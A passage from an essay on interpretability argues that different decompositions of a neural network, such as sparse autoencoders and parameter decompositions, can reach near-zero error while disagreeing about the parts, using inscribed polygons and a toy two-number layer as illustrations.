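The monist might still expect competing decompositions to agree more as their errors shrink. The theorem by Nelson and colleagues supports this for sparse autoencoders that meet its conditions, but the autoencoders they trained on a real language model were too inaccurate for the theorem to guarantee much agreement.

Without such conditions, descriptions can converge on the same object while their parts remain different. For example, if two squares are drawn inside a circle with their corners on its edge, one turned 45 degrees from the other, each covers about 64% of the circle. Two 100-sided polygons drawn the same way, one turned slightly from the other, each cover about 99.9%. Both polygons are nearly identical to the circle, but their corners are still in different places, and the circle has no corners for either set to match.

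The two-number layer behaves similarly. Suppose a description may use only one part for each input. For the input (5, 3), the best copying part gives (5, 0), while the averaging part gives (4, 4), which is closer. For the input (5, 1), the copying part gives (5, 0) and the averaging part gives (3, 3), so copying is closer. If the description may use both parts, either pair gives exactly the right answer for every input, so the choice between the pairs no longer affects the error.

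The same is true of any parameter decomposition, since all the components together restore the original weights. The most accurate setting of the variable description that Bushnaq and colleagues propose would therefore run the whole network, as would the most accurate setting of any rival whose components have the same sum. A description can also be free of error without dividing the network, just as the trivial model had a perfect score without naming any intermediate steps. If being most faithful only means having the least error, the undivided network is always tied for most faithful, even though it doesn't identify any parts.

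The monist can exclude the undivided network by requiring a decomposition to have parts, and can exclude badly chosen parts by testing which ones the network needs on each input. For some networks, this leaves a useful exact description. Olah's absolute-value network, for example, divides without error into two neurons for each position, and at least one neuron in each pair is inactive on any input. For a language model, requiring short descriptions will probably reintroduce some error, and the monist then has to say how much error to accept for simpler parts.
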